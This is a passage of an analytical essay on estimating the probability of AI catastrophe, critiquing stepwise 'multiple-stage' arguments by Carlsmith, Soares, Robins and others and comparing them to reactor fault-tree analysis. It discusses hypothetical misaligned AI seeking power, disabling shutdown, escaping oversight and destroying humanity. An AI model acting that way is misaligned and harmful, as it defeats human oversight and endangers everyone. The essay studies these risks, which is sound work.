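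Shapira has his own list of stages, the "Doom Train". It consists of eleven claims that would each undermine the case for catastrophe, such as that human-level AI isn't coming soon, that AI won't be a physical threat, or that a misaligned superintelligence would spare us. The blogger Liam Robins, who debated him in 2025, took this to imply that anyone who doesn't believe in AI doom must agree with at least one of the claims. That doesn't follow if people are uncertain about the claims. Someone could be 90% sure that each claim is false, assuming the earlier ones are false, and still think catastrophe is only 31% likely.

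Robins gave each of the eleven claims a probability and combined them. The result in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) was 42%, up from 37.5% a year earlier. Eleven stages must average about 92% each to multiply to 42%. He could go that high because he found several of the claims, including that AI can't go far beyond human intelligence, implausible from the start. Like the group who answered Kaufman's questions about cryonics, he worked through a long list without getting a very small probability.

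His published estimate was nevertheless only 2.76% (*My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins, 2025), which he later gave as 3.38%. Robins had got 37.5% from the stages and then cut it more than tenfold because earlier predictions of the world's end had failed, superforecasters thought the risk was low, and AI developers and government officials, who should know most, didn't seem alarmed. Most of the reduction came from this later cut, though a reader who saw such a low figure at the end of an eleven-item list might well have suspected the multiple-stage fallacy.

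In 2026 he decided that this adjustment had been a mistake. Most earlier prophets of doom had no scientific expertise, he now argued, and officials might have stayed quiet out of ignorance or fear for their careers. By then, many AI developers were warning of the danger themselves. He kept only the superforecasters, whose median estimate was a 0.88% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. He gave their figure a weight of 60%, down from 80% the year before, partly because they had greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. This produced the new total:

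0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

Robins takes the outside view once, on the whole outcome, which avoids Harms's objection to taking it at every stage. But he acknowledges that the 60% is largely arbitrary and that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale instead. Averaging the log odds with the same weights would have given 4.9%, which differs from his answer by a factor of more than three. By comparison, a year of rapid progress in AI had raised the product of his stages by less than five percentage points.

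## Whether the label works against any stepwise argument

Shapira warned Bentham's Bulldog about the multiple-stage fallacy without knowing which of the five numbers was wrong. He could have said the same about any list of stages with a small product, including a correct one. Yudkowsky described the danger of such warnings in *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007), nine years before he named the fallacy. He recalls telling an acquaintance that clever people are good at arguing against whatever they dislike. The next time the man disliked something Yudkowsky said, he accused Yudkowsky of being a sophisticated arguer, without pointing to any particular flaw. Yudkowsky calls this a "Fully General Counterargument", meaning an objection that someone could raise against any argument of a given kind, whatever its merits.

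After experiences like this, Yudkowsky tried to always warn people how they might misuse the idea of overconfidence before he taught it to them. In his 2016 post, he warns that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to add stages, but not that a motivated believer will be tempted to see the fallacy in every low estimate.

An accusation is informative only if people make it more often when it is true. Suppose half of all low stepwise estimates are badly wrong. If critics accuse 90% of the bad estimates and 30% of the good ones of the multiple-stage fallacy, someone who hears the accusation should become 75% confident that the estimate is bad. If critics accuse 90% of both, that person's confidence should stay at 50%. So whether the accusation has become fully general depends on how selectively people use it.

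Yudkowsky doesn't seem to apply the label selectively. He has said that he has never seen an informal breakdown in which the conclusion needed every premise. If he would object to every such breakdown, we can infer from his objection to Carlsmith's report only that Carlsmith multiplied several probabilities and got a small one. Harms is more selective, and says where he thinks Bentham's Bulldog went wrong.

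Yudkowsky accuses stepwise estimates of the same defect. According to Arbital, you can make "almost any kind of proposition" look improbable this way, including things that actually happen. A method that gave a low number for everything would be useless, but stepwise estimates don't always come out low. One of the people who answered Kaufman's 24 questions about cryonics ended up at 1 in 2, and Robins got 42% from eleven stages. The method may still often give answers that are too low.

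### The case against the label

The counter-charge has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone can describe any future event as a series of stages.
2. Calling an estimate a multiple-stage fallacy doesn't identify a wrong number.
3. So people can use the label to dismiss an estimate without saying how likely they think its weakest stage is.

The first premise is true even of ordinary events. For a shop to open tomorrow, the owner has to wake up, get to work and find the key. Some outcomes also have many separate requirements, which is what Carlsmith meant by "true conjunctiveness". A critic therefore can't object to a list merely because it is long.

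The second is true of the label but not of the three mistakes Yudkowsky lists under it. For example, others can check a critic's claim that a particular number doesn't account for the earlier stages.

The conclusion matters most for people with very high estimates. Someone who thinks a five-stage catastrophe is 95% likely, and sees no other route to it, has to average about 99% per stage. If asked why they are 99% sure that ordinary training will fail to align AI, they might find it easier to reject the whole exercise. Soares instead supplied his own six numbers, and Harms argued against individual stages. The counter-charge therefore describes a way people could abuse the label, but it is unclear how often they do.

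### One name for a method and its misuse

An early reader of Yudkowsky's post asked whether the fallacy was breaking an event into stages or making the mistakes he listed. The reader thought Yudkowsky had pointed to real mistakes in Silver's forecast, but in Kaufman's case seemed to object to the many stages without making an argument.

This objection accuses him of equivocation, which means using a term in two senses within one argument. Written out, the argument would be:

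- A stepwise estimate with a low answer is a multiple-stage fallacy.
- A fallacy is a mistake.
- So this stepwise estimate, which has a low answer, is a mistake.

The first line uses "fallacy" for a procedure and the second uses it for an error. Someone who thinks people should never use the procedure can accept both lines without equivocating, but then has to show that the procedure is always a mistake.

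Other readers disagreed about whether the name was to blame. One disliked names of the form "the XXX fallacy" and cited the "unsubstantiated swipe" at Kaufman as an example of why. Another thought the swipe was a separate problem. The reply was that once a kind of reasoning has been labelled a fallacy, a critic can point to an example of it without feeling any need to explain what is wrong with it.

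The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks this is a problem with fallacy names in general. Persuasion's *The Fallacy Fallacy* sets out the "Fallacy Fork", a dilemma that he and two colleagues published in 2015. If you define a fallacy strictly, as an invalid form of deduction, you will rarely find one in real life, but if you loosen the definition until it fits real arguments, it also fits good ones. In a passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), Boudry says that he looked for clear-cut fallacies and mostly found none. He suspects that students assigned to find some expand the definition.

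The multiple-stage fallacy fits this pattern fairly well. Its strict form is multiplying unconditional probabilities for events that depend on one another. That is plainly wrong, but Kaufman, Carlsmith and Bentham's Bulldog all said their numbers were conditional, and Silver may have meant his to be. The loose form covers every low stepwise estimate, including the correct calculation for ten coin tosses. Critics usually have in mind the error of updating too little on the earlier stages, which is a matter of degree.

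Boudry reports that many readers disagreed with him. The blogger and podcaster Steven Novella said Boudry needed to "get out more", since people who argue with believers in pseudoscience meet plenty of real fallacies. Novella may be right, but the best-known writers accused of the multiple-stage fallacy are careful, and few of them made the strict error.

A LessWrong commenter jokingly accused critics of stepwise arguments of the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the chain rule of probability is false. This would be a poor reply to Yudkowsky, who tells people to multiply conditional probabilities. The commenter's serious complaint was that too many readers had remembered the fallacy's name but forgotten the mistakes it stands for.

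### The charge turned on pessimists

The joke about the chain rule appeared under a dialogue that makes the charge against people who expect catastrophe. Its characters are Doomimir, a pessimist, and Simplicia, who isn't convinced.

Doomimir argues that developers can correct an AI system only while it is weaker than people. Once it is stronger, a misaligned system will kill everyone, so alignment has to work on the "first critical try". Doomimir says that if two dozen things change between the safe period and the dangerous one, and developers foresee three-quarters of them, some of their solutions will still fail the first time, and nobody will have prepared for the rest.

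Simplicia asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy. If something is 90% likely and someone splits it into 24 requirements, each requirement needs a probability of about 99.6%, and a person who gives each one 95% gets 29% overall. She says a sceptic could once have argued in the same way that AI would never make pictures people enjoy, because it would have to get hands, birds, composition and colour all right. Image generators exist because these problems aren't independent.

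She suggests that the common factor is generalisation, a trained system's ability to behave well in situations its training didn't include. She thinks neural networks favour simple patterns that often carry over to new cases. For illustration, suppose there is a 70% chance that good behaviour generalises well. If it does, each of the 24 changes has a 99.5% chance of causing no disaster, and if it doesn't, each has a 50% chance. Each change on its own therefore has about an 85% chance of going well. Multiplying that figure across all 24 changes gives under 2%, but the correct chance that they all go well is 62%.

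Doomimir replies only that this is a stupid question, and the dialogue ends with Simplicia asking the audience for an answer.

Commenters raised several objections to the analogy. One pointed out that developers didn't get image generators right on the first try. The early ones were crazy, and people improved them gradually because a bad picture does no harm. This is a good objection, since the dispute is about a case that may allow no second try. But it doesn't answer Simplicia's question about independence, because having only one try makes each failure more serious without making the failures less closely linked.

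The commenter who had joked about the chain rule suggested judging the next stage by how a team had handled earlier problems. If the team keeps fixing problems only after noticing them, each fix is evidence that it will fail to prevent the next one too. There is somewhat more reason to hope that a team will prevent the dangerous problems if it prevented all the earlier ones, while the stakes were low. Two teams that have solved every problem so far could therefore warrant different probabilities of solving the next.

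Another reply described a route to survival that Doomimir had left out. The dangerous period might never arrive if people kept improving their methods of control, so that a system powerful enough to kill everyone today would be harmless by the time anyone built it. The commenter thought controlling superintelligence was about as doubtful as aligning it, so this route may add little to the chance of survival.

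An outcome and its opposite can't both have a low probability, as a commenter under *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* pointed out. Suppose one person multiplies the stages of a catastrophe and gets 3%, while another multiplies the requirements for survival and also gets 3%. At least one of them is badly wrong, but accusing both of the multiple-stage fallacy because their calculations have many stages doesn't show which.

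### A six-stage argument against six-stage arguments

A commenter on AronT's *Multiple stages of fallacy* defended the charge, claiming that if you multiply six or more stages and get a tiny number, there is at least a 90% chance that you have severely underestimated the true odds. The commenter argued that even a skilled estimator has only a 90% chance of not underestimating the first stage. Later stages are harder because each depends on more earlier events, so the chances fall to 80%, 70%, 60%, 55% and 50%. Multiplying all six figures gives an 8% chance of not underestimating any stage.

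The comment, which may be partly a joke, multiplies six guesses and gets a small number. If its conclusion is true, there is at least a 90% chance that 8% is a severe underestimate. The calculation also doesn't account for how someone who underestimates one stage is probably inclined to underestimate others. If the errors were as strongly correlated as these six numbers allow, the chance of underestimating no stage would be 50%.

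The larger problem is that 8% is the chance that no stage's estimate is too low, and the product can still be right or too high when one estimate is too low, because others may be too high. Suppose each of the six estimates is independently as likely to be too high as too low, by the same factor. The chance that none is too low is only 1 in 64, yet the product is no more likely to be too low than too high.

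With the comment's own numbers, the result depends on what "not underestimating" a stage means. If it means getting the stage exactly right, the product is too low 92% of the time, though often only slightly. If it means overestimating the stage by the same factor as the underestimates, the product is too low 8% of the time and too high 70% of the time. The comment gives no reason to prefer the first reading. People probably do find later stages harder to judge, but harder judgments produce larger errors, which could go in either direction.

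### What a general warning can justify

A warning about a common bias can be useful even if it doesn't refute any particular estimate. A doctor who knows that patients tend to understate how much they drink has good reason to question the next patient more closely, even though that patient may be answering accurately.

How much the warning should change someone's estimate depends on how common and how large the bias is. Suppose half of all stepwise estimates of 2% are too low by a factor of four, and the rest are right. Someone who knows nothing else about such an estimate should raise it to 5%, which is a substantial correction but still leaves the outcome unlikely. The correction would be smaller if some of the other estimates were too high, and Bentham's Bulldog points out that people also make that error.

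In 2016 one reader of Yudkowsky's post saw no evidence that the bias was common and worried more about overconfidence based on flimsy models. Another replied that, according to Yudkowsky, people who have been warned about overconfidence misjudge whether they have corrected too much or too little, rather than consistently correcting too little. If a community punishes people more for sounding overconfident than underconfident, its members could end up worse calibrated than before the warning.

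A third reader found this puzzling, because a tiny probability is a very confident prediction. The two observations are compatible. Suppose someone gives each of ten stages 80%, and the right figure is 95%. They are underconfident about every stage, but the product is 11% instead of 60%, so they are far too confident that the outcome won't happen.

### What a specific charge has to name

To show that a particular estimate is too low, a critic has to identify at least one of these faults:

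- a stage whose conditional probability is too low, and what the earlier stages should have taught the estimator about it;
- a route by which the outcome could happen although a listed stage fails;
- a needless split, in which two stages describe nearly the same event or the estimator counts one reason at both.

The critic should also suggest a replacement number, so that others can see how much the fault matters. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that the opposite charge, that someone has added up too many routes, needs the same kind of support.

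The discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a paper by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, is a good example. The paper multiplies ten conditional probabilities to estimate the chance of AI that could do nearly all human work at or below human cost. The first five concern technical and industrial progress, such as much cheaper computing, and multiply to 1.1%. The other five are the chances that wars, regulation, pandemics and other shocks don't derail that progress. All ten multiply to 0.4%.

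One critic began with only the label, giving the paper little weight because it seemed "a central example of the multiple stage fallacy", but then looked for specific faults. The paper gave war a 30% chance of derailing progress, largely because of the danger to Taiwan's chip industry. The critic objected that by that stage the estimate already assumes that chip production is expanding massively, which would make Taiwan much less important. The paper's side called this "a great criticism" and conceded that the number might reflect today's distribution of factories too closely.

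The critic also named missing routes. If a shock could derail progress, another could speed it up, such as a race between countries, an investment boom or scientific breakthroughs by an early, expensive AI. The reply accepted that the paper had given these no explicit probability and that including them would produce much higher numbers. The effects differ greatly in size:

| Version of the estimate | Chance by 2043 |
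|---|---|
| As published | 0.4% |
| War has a 10% chance of derailing progress, not 30% | 0.5% |
| Nothing derails progress | 1.1% |
| Three added routes, with a 1% chance each | 3.3% |
| Three added routes, with a 5% chance each | 14% |

The 10% for war is only an illustration, but the third row shows that no correction to the five shocks could raise the estimate above 1.1%. The added routes matter far more. The critic's main example gave each of them 5%, which sounds modest but is a guess, so the critic risks the reverse fallacy. The critic also admitted that if progress is usually decades behind schedule, a sudden boost is less likely to make up the difference. Because the objection included numbers, both sides could see what it depended on.

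The critic's deeper objection was that better algorithms, faster learning, cheaper computing and better robots are all parts of one trend. But the critic did not say how much this common factor should raise any of the estimates. When another reader raised a similar point, the reply was that the paper already allowed for such links, and that its 46% for chip production would otherwise have been much lower. It is hard to judge who was right without a proposed alternative to the 46%.

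Yudkowsky misused the label when he attacked Kaufman's cryonics estimate. He wrongly called the probabilities unconditional, accused Kaufman of neglecting other routes but named none, and didn't say which of the 31 risks was too high. One reader who looked for the errors found no obvious ones. Kaufman did accept criticism of his lines for "other" problems from a friend called Jim, who told him which numbers to look at, and he changed them.

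## Checking an estimate by breaking down survival instead

Someone who suspects that a stepwise estimate is too low, but can't find the faulty number, can also estimate the probability that humanity avoids catastrophe. A breakdown of how that could happen is called a survival decomposition. AI either causes an existential catastrophe by a given date or it doesn't, so the two probabilities must add up to 100%. If they add up to much less, at least one is too low.

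### Why restating the premises is no check

The second estimate has to be able to disagree with the first. Carlsmith's positively phrased versions of his argument can't do this. His three premises have probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which give a 4.55% chance of catastrophe. Turned around, they become three ways to survive:

- nobody can build APS systems by 2070 (35%);
- people can build them, but safe ones aren't much harder to build (65% × 65% = 42.25%);
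- safe ones are much harder to build, but the dangerous ones don't cause a catastrophe (65% × 35% × 80% = 18.2%).

These add up to 95.45%, which together with 4.55% makes exactly 100%. The same would happen with any other numbers. For premises with probabilities p, q and r:

(1 − p) + p(1 − q) + pq(1 − r) = 1 − pqr

An estimator would pass this test whether they gave every premise 1% or 99%. Reading the positive version might still lead someone to reconsider a number, as Carlsmith hoped, but the sum itself provides no evidence about whether the numbers are right.

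Soares asked for a list of things that must all go right for humanity to survive. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he says the real difficulty is "reconciling a conjunctive account of catastrophe with a conjunctive account of survival". Each list tends to lower the estimated probability of its own outcome, so the two estimates can contradict each other.

### Soares's three conditions

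Soares supposes, for example, that humanity will survive to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is technically fairly easy, and the research culture is competent and takes alignment seriously. Someone trying to sound suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which Soares says aren't his own numbers. Multiplied together, they give a 22.5% chance of survival.

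Together with Carlsmith's 5% chance of catastrophe, this leaves 72.5% unaccounted for. If the survival figure is right, catastrophe is 77.5% likely, and Carlsmith's six premises would have to average about 96%. If the catastrophe figure is right, Soares's three conditions would have to average about 98%. Most people would hesitate to give either set of numbers, but anyone who rejects both must also reject at least one of the lists. Scaling the two figures up in proportion so they add up to 100% would put catastrophe at about 18%, but there is no good reason to do this, since the whole gap may come from one list.

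Carlsmith found the example helpful but replied that survival doesn't strictly need all three conditions. Humanity has some chance even if powerful AI arrives within 20 years, and a research community that isn't very competent might still solve a fairly easy problem. He therefore thought the argument depended mainly on how likely it is that all three are necessary, which he found hard to express as a probability.

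One way around that difficulty is to estimate the chance of survival when a condition fails. If the conditions are independent, there is a 22.5% chance that all three hold, 45% that exactly one fails, 27.5% that exactly two fail and 5% that all three fail. The chance of survival then depends on how many failures humanity can withstand:

| What survival requires | Chance of survival | Chance of catastrophe |
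|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 22.5% | 77.5% |
| All three, with a 50% chance of survival if one fails | 45% | 55% |
| Any two | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| Any one | 95% | 5% |

The last row matches Carlsmith's estimate only by coincidence. The table shows that two people could agree on all three original probabilities and still disagree about whether humanity will probably survive.

People can also pad a list of survival requirements. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* makes this objection to the much longer list that Soares published in 2022. One requirement is that people work on alignment as a central part of AI development, which the post says has basically happened already. Another is that some way of using AI would prevent the world's destruction, which the post considers more than 95% likely if the other requirements hold. If the right number for each is 97%, an estimator who cautiously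 writes 80% for both cuts the estimated chance of survival by about a third. Here the multiple-stage fallacy makes catastrophe look too likely.

### Reaching a date and reaching safety

Lifland made the related complaint that the premises in Carlsmith's report encourage readers to ask whether a particular AI system will disempower humanity. He wanted them to ask how humanity could reach a state in which such a catastrophe is extremely unlikely because nobody will deploy a system capable of it. He compared this to strategy board games, in which players often aim for positions from which they are likely to win. For humanity, such a position might be one in which the main developers have slowed down, trustworthy AI systems watch for dangerous ones, and weaker AI does a great deal of alignment research.

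The difference matters most when there are many developers. If 20 developers each have an independent 3% chance of releasing a disastrous system, there is a 46% chance that at least one does. A reader who pictures a single company may think only of the 3%.

Lifland's 30% estimate came from giving Carlsmith's six premises probabilities of 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%. He expected to put the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35 to 40%. Most of his disagreement with Carlsmith is therefore about the six premises, especially the difficulty of alignment and the chance that an AI's attempt to gain power succeeds completely. He thought that framing the problem around one system at a time leads people to give such premises probabilities that are too low, which may explain part of the disagreement.

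Carlsmith replied that asking how to reach a nearly ideal future would be too broad, because it would bring in misuse, disasters unrelated to AI, and mediocre futures. He agreed that the world needs to reach a state in which nobody deploys AI that would disempower humanity, and that his report could have said so more clearly.

One difficulty with this check is that humanity could reach 2070 without a catastrophe and still be in great danger. A 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 40% chance of lasting safety by then are consistent if there is a 55% chance that neither has happened. Anyone who compares a catastrophe estimate with a list of what lasting safety requires has to allow for this third possibility.

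Soares's example has the same problem. If nobody can build APS systems by 2070, they can't have killed anyone by then, no matter how hard alignment is or how bad the research culture is. Carlsmith puts the chance that nobody can build them by then at 35%, which is more than the 22.5% chance of survival in the example.

### Four survival stories

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), estimate the risk from AI by listing the main ways humanity could survive it:

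- technical plateau, in which scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- cultural plateau, in which humanity bans the research that would make it so;
- alignment, in which extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity;
- oversight, in which people can reliably detect and disable any system that wants to.

They consider the next few thousand years. Their definition of destruction includes near-extinction and a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives, but not one in which AI systems hold political power while leaving people a good deal of personal freedom.

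Cappelen and colleagues object to each story. AI has improved quickly, and even human-level systems could be dangerous if millions of them ran the economy and the armed forces. A ban would need worldwide agreement, but each country would gain by breaking it. AI's goals could come into conflict with people's because resources are scarce and people try to control AI. Oversight depends on fallible people and equipment, such as a shutdown switch that might not work.

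Their argument against oversight also relies on the long period they consider. A one-in-a-thousand chance of destruction every year would mean a 63% chance within a thousand years. Like Harms's parody about surviving each year of a century, that calculation ignores what people would learn from a long period of safety. Cappelen and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that AI would keep gaining new abilities, so a good record with older systems would be weaker evidence about the latest ones, though it is hard to know how much weaker.

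To get P(doom), they multiply the chances that each story fails, assuming that the earlier ones have failed. They illustrate the range with several imaginary estimators:

| Estimator | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
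| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They add a hesitant pessimist who gives each story between 5% and 25%, and report a P(doom) between roughly 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, because 24% is the result of giving each of the four stories 30%, not 25%.

Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's numbers and conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". They argue that to put the risk below 5%, even someone who is 80% sure of a technical or cultural plateau needs to be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work if there were no plateau. They call this a strong attitude, but giving alignment and oversight a 50% chance of success each is enough to reach 75%. Their argument shows that people can't dismiss the risk without being confident about something, but not that a figure slightly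 below 5% is unreasonable.

### Whether the charge applies to the survival stories

The doom figure in *AI Survival Stories* comes from multiplying probabilities across stages, so the multiple-stage fallacy could affect it as easily as it could affect Carlsmith's. Although the paper emphasizes survival, it does not do what Soares asked for, because any one of its four stories is enough to save humanity. It closely resembles Bentham's Bulldog's list of five safeguards. Starting from survival leaves the arithmetic the same but changes who has to defend a claim. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, describes the approach as assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then considering what might prevent this.

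The most familiar error would be updating too little after the earlier survival stories fail. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, points out that people's best tool for overseeing AI would probably be other AI, which helps only if it is aligned. Suppose half of the promising methods of oversight depend on aligned AI. Once alignment has failed, oversight's chance of success should drop from 50% to 25%, and the moderate optimist's P(doom) rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. If a third of the methods depend on alignment, another third on a ban and the rest on neither, P(doom) rises to 10.4%.

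The exact figures assume that the methods are equally promising, which Grossi admits is controversial. But the direction seems right, and Cappelen and colleagues themselves accept that strategic conflict between people and AI would make both alignment and oversight harder. Grossi adds that a failed attempt at a ban could also weaken oversight. If research funding disappeared and somebody built a powerful system anyway, the methods for controlling it might be out of date.

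Leaving out a survival story has the opposite effect and makes P(doom) too high. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, gives the example of a world with many superhuman AI systems, some of them misaligned and outside anyone's control, where none can take over because the others would stop it. He compares this to humans, who have not yet destroyed humanity because individuals lack the power and large groups of would-be destroyers find it hard to cooperate.

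Cappelen and colleagues had counted such cases as oversight. Dung replies that which category a scenario belongs to matters less than whether the estimator thought of it when choosing the number. He also rejects adding a final item for "everything else", because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they have no concrete idea of.

In Grossi's example, the moderate optimist adds an "other" story to cover the unknown ones and gives it a 50% chance, which cuts P(doom) to 3.1%. If "other" turns out to contain four stories, and each gets 50%, P(doom) falls to 0.4%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for choosing a number, and that P(doom) can be stated only on some assumption about the unknown stories. The example doesn't fully support this, because someone who meant the 50% for the whole category should give each of its four parts about 16%, which leaves P(doom) at 3.1%.

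### Upper and lower bounds

Dung proposes using both kinds of list. A list of what catastrophe requires, such as Carlsmith's premises, gives a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe. A list of ways to survive gives an upper bound, because it may omit some. If someone's lower bound is higher than their upper bound, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

The comparison works only if both lists concern the same outcome. Carlsmith's definition of catastrophe includes comfortable worlds in which people have permanently lost all say over their future, but Cappelen and colleagues count some of these worlds as survival. The difference in time frames matters less, since a catastrophe by 2070 would also fall within the next few thousand years.

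In a published reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound, and are willing to add a world of many AI systems as a fifth story. They doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. They think it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason not on the list. The comparison makes their method look more reliable than it is, because people know from experience why guests miss parties but have no such experience of surviving superintelligent AI.

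The fifth story may not be very likely either. Suppose that 40% of superintelligent systems would be aligned. If there were only one system, humanity would have a 40% chance of survival. If there were many and they bargained, the aligned ones might secure about 40% of the world's resources for humanity, which would be enough to survive. But Cappelen and colleagues note that the systems might fight instead, that misaligned ones might find it easy to kill everyone, and that aligned ones might be less capable. If the fifth story has a 20% chance of success, it lowers the moderate optimist's P(doom) from 6.25% to 5% and the pessimist's from 66% to 52%.

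Another critic disputes one of the inputs, a disagreement that would remain however the stages were arranged. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, argues that Cappelen and colleagues haven't shown that extremely powerful AI would enter destructive conflict with humanity. Countries, for example, often have conflicting goals without destroying each other. Cappelen and colleagues answer that countries deter one another because their powers are roughly comparable, which might not be true of people and superintelligent AI. They add that their argument needs only a fairly modest chance that alignment fails.

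### A procedure for checking an estimate

An estimator can combine these ideas in five steps:

1. Define catastrophe and survival so that exactly one of them must happen by the chosen date.
2. List what each outcome requires, and estimate the two lists separately, preferably with different people.
3. Add the results. If they are far from 100%, look for ways to reach either outcome although something on its list fails.
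4. Merge neighbouring stages, or split one, and judge the new stages afresh. If the total changes much, the answer depends on how the list divides up the outcome.
5. Change one input at a time to find which would close the gap, and investigate that one.

Carlsmith estimates a 5.1% chance of catastrophe, while Soares's example gives a 22.5% chance of survival. To compare them on the same outcome, survival until 2070, we first count the 35% chance that nobody can build APS systems by then as survival. The example gives a 50% chance of at least 20 years to prepare. If 35 of those 50 percentage points are cases without APS systems, the other 15 are cases in which such systems arrive by 2070 after at least 20 years. Only these cases need the other two conditions, so they add 15% × 75% × 60%, or about 7 percentage points, and the chance of survival rises to 42%.

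In the remaining 58% of cases, people can build APS systems by 2070 and at least one of Soares's conditions fails. His example assumes that humanity never survives these cases, while Carlsmith's estimate implies that it survives 91% of them. The gap is therefore due to one input, the chance of surviving powerful AI when preparation, alignment or the research culture falls short. If that chance were 50%, the probability of catastrophe by 2070 would be 29%. Carlsmith and Soares could investigate this chance by discussing how much damage early failures would do and whether people would learn from them in time.

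The moderate optimist in *AI Survival Stories* shows why merging is useful. This person gives alignment and oversight a 50% chance each, which implies a 75% chance of surviving extremely powerful AI. If they would put that chance at 50% when asked directly, P(doom) doubles to 12.5%. They then have to decide whether alignment and oversight offer two separate chances of survival, or whether whatever makes one fail would usually make the other fail too.

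Two results can add up to 100% and still both be wrong. An estimator who remembers the first answer may choose the second to fit it, and both lists may rest on the same mistaken belief about AI. We should also expect the total to fall slightly short of 100%, because listing an outcome's requirements tends to make it seem less likely. A total of 90% may reflect only this effect, but a total of 30% means that at least one list has a serious fault.

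## Accident probabilities calculated for reactors and the Space Shuttle

Engineers have been multiplying probabilities to estimate the risk of rare accidents since the 1960s. Some of those accidents have since happened, so the estimates can be compared with outcomes, which is not yet possible for estimates of AI catastrophe. The engineers' calculations resemble stepwise estimates of AI risk because a serious accident usually requires several safeguards to fail. One difference is that engineers often know how frequently a pump or a valve breaks.

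### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts with a failure, such as a reactor's emergency cooling not working, and traces it back to the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. Suppose the cooling fails if both of its pumps fail, or if their power supply does. If the pumps have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing together and the power supply has a 2 in 10,000 chance of failing, the cooling has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of failing.

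An event tree runs forwards from an initial fault, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the cooling then fails 3 times in 10,000, this path leads to melted fuel about 3 times in 10 million years. Engineers calculate the probability of each path and add together the paths that lead to the same accident.

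The whole procedure is called probabilistic risk assessment. According to NASA (2016), it covers what can go wrong, how likely that is and what the consequences would be. Analysts add up the probabilities of many paths to an accident, so they don't treat the probability of one sequence as the probability of the accident. The total can still leave out paths that nobody thought of.

### Two pumps that fail together

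Suppose a reactor has two pumps, either of which can cool it, and each fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a one-in-a-million chance that both will fail together. But if a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a technician fitting the same wrong part to each, both will fail about once in 10,000 times, which is 100 times as often as the multiplication suggested.

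Engineers call this common-cause failure. The chain rule still gives the right answer if the second pump's chance of failing, once the first has failed, is set at one in ten rather than one in 1,000. If the shared failures would also disable a third identical pump, adding one leaves the risk at about one in 10,000, whereas assuming independence would give one in a billion.

Treating equipment failures as independent is the same mistake as ignoring a political candidate's underlying strength when multiplying the stages of a campaign, but the error can be much larger when the probabilities are small. If two events each have a 50% chance, the chance of both is at most 50%, twice the 25% that multiplying gives. If two pumps each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of both failing could be as high as 1 in 1,000, which is 1,000 times the one in a million that multiplying gives.

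### The Reactor Safety Study

The first full-scale assessment of this kind was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known as WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study, which took three years and cost about $4 million. His team estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). For the 100 reactors expected in the United States by 1980, this meant a 1 in 200 chance of a meltdown each year. The team considered its probabilities uncertain by a factor of five in either direction.

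An earlier figure came from a 1957 government poll of experts about an accident in which a reactor lost its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed. The experts put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, although officials admitted that nobody knew the exact probability. That accident was worse than a core melt alone, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

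Rasmussen's team conceded that it couldn't prove it had considered every accident, but thought its systematic search was unlikely to have missed one that would significantly change the total risk. Critics doubted this, and in 1977 the Commission appointed a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work.

### The Lewis review

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound but poorly applied in places. They couldn't tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. They were sure its uncertainty was larger than a factor of five, but couldn't say by how much.

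One of their examples concerned control rods, which shut a reactor down. Each rod had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. If three neighbouring rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a trillion. If all three fail in 1% of the cases in which one does, the chance is one in a million. Rasmussen's team took the geometric mean of these two figures, which is one in a billion. The ordinary average is about one in two million, or 500 times as high. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this choice "boggles the mind". Bates's readers argued about the same choice between averages.

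The total was less sensitive than this one step. Even if the rods' share had been one in a million, it would have made up less than a tenth of the WASH-1400 estimate for a shutdown failure. The Commission's staff later estimated the chance of such a failure from 659 reactor-years of experience, during which a test had found one shutdown system not working. They got about 6 in 100,000 each time a reactor needed to shut down, four or five times the WASH-1400 estimate.

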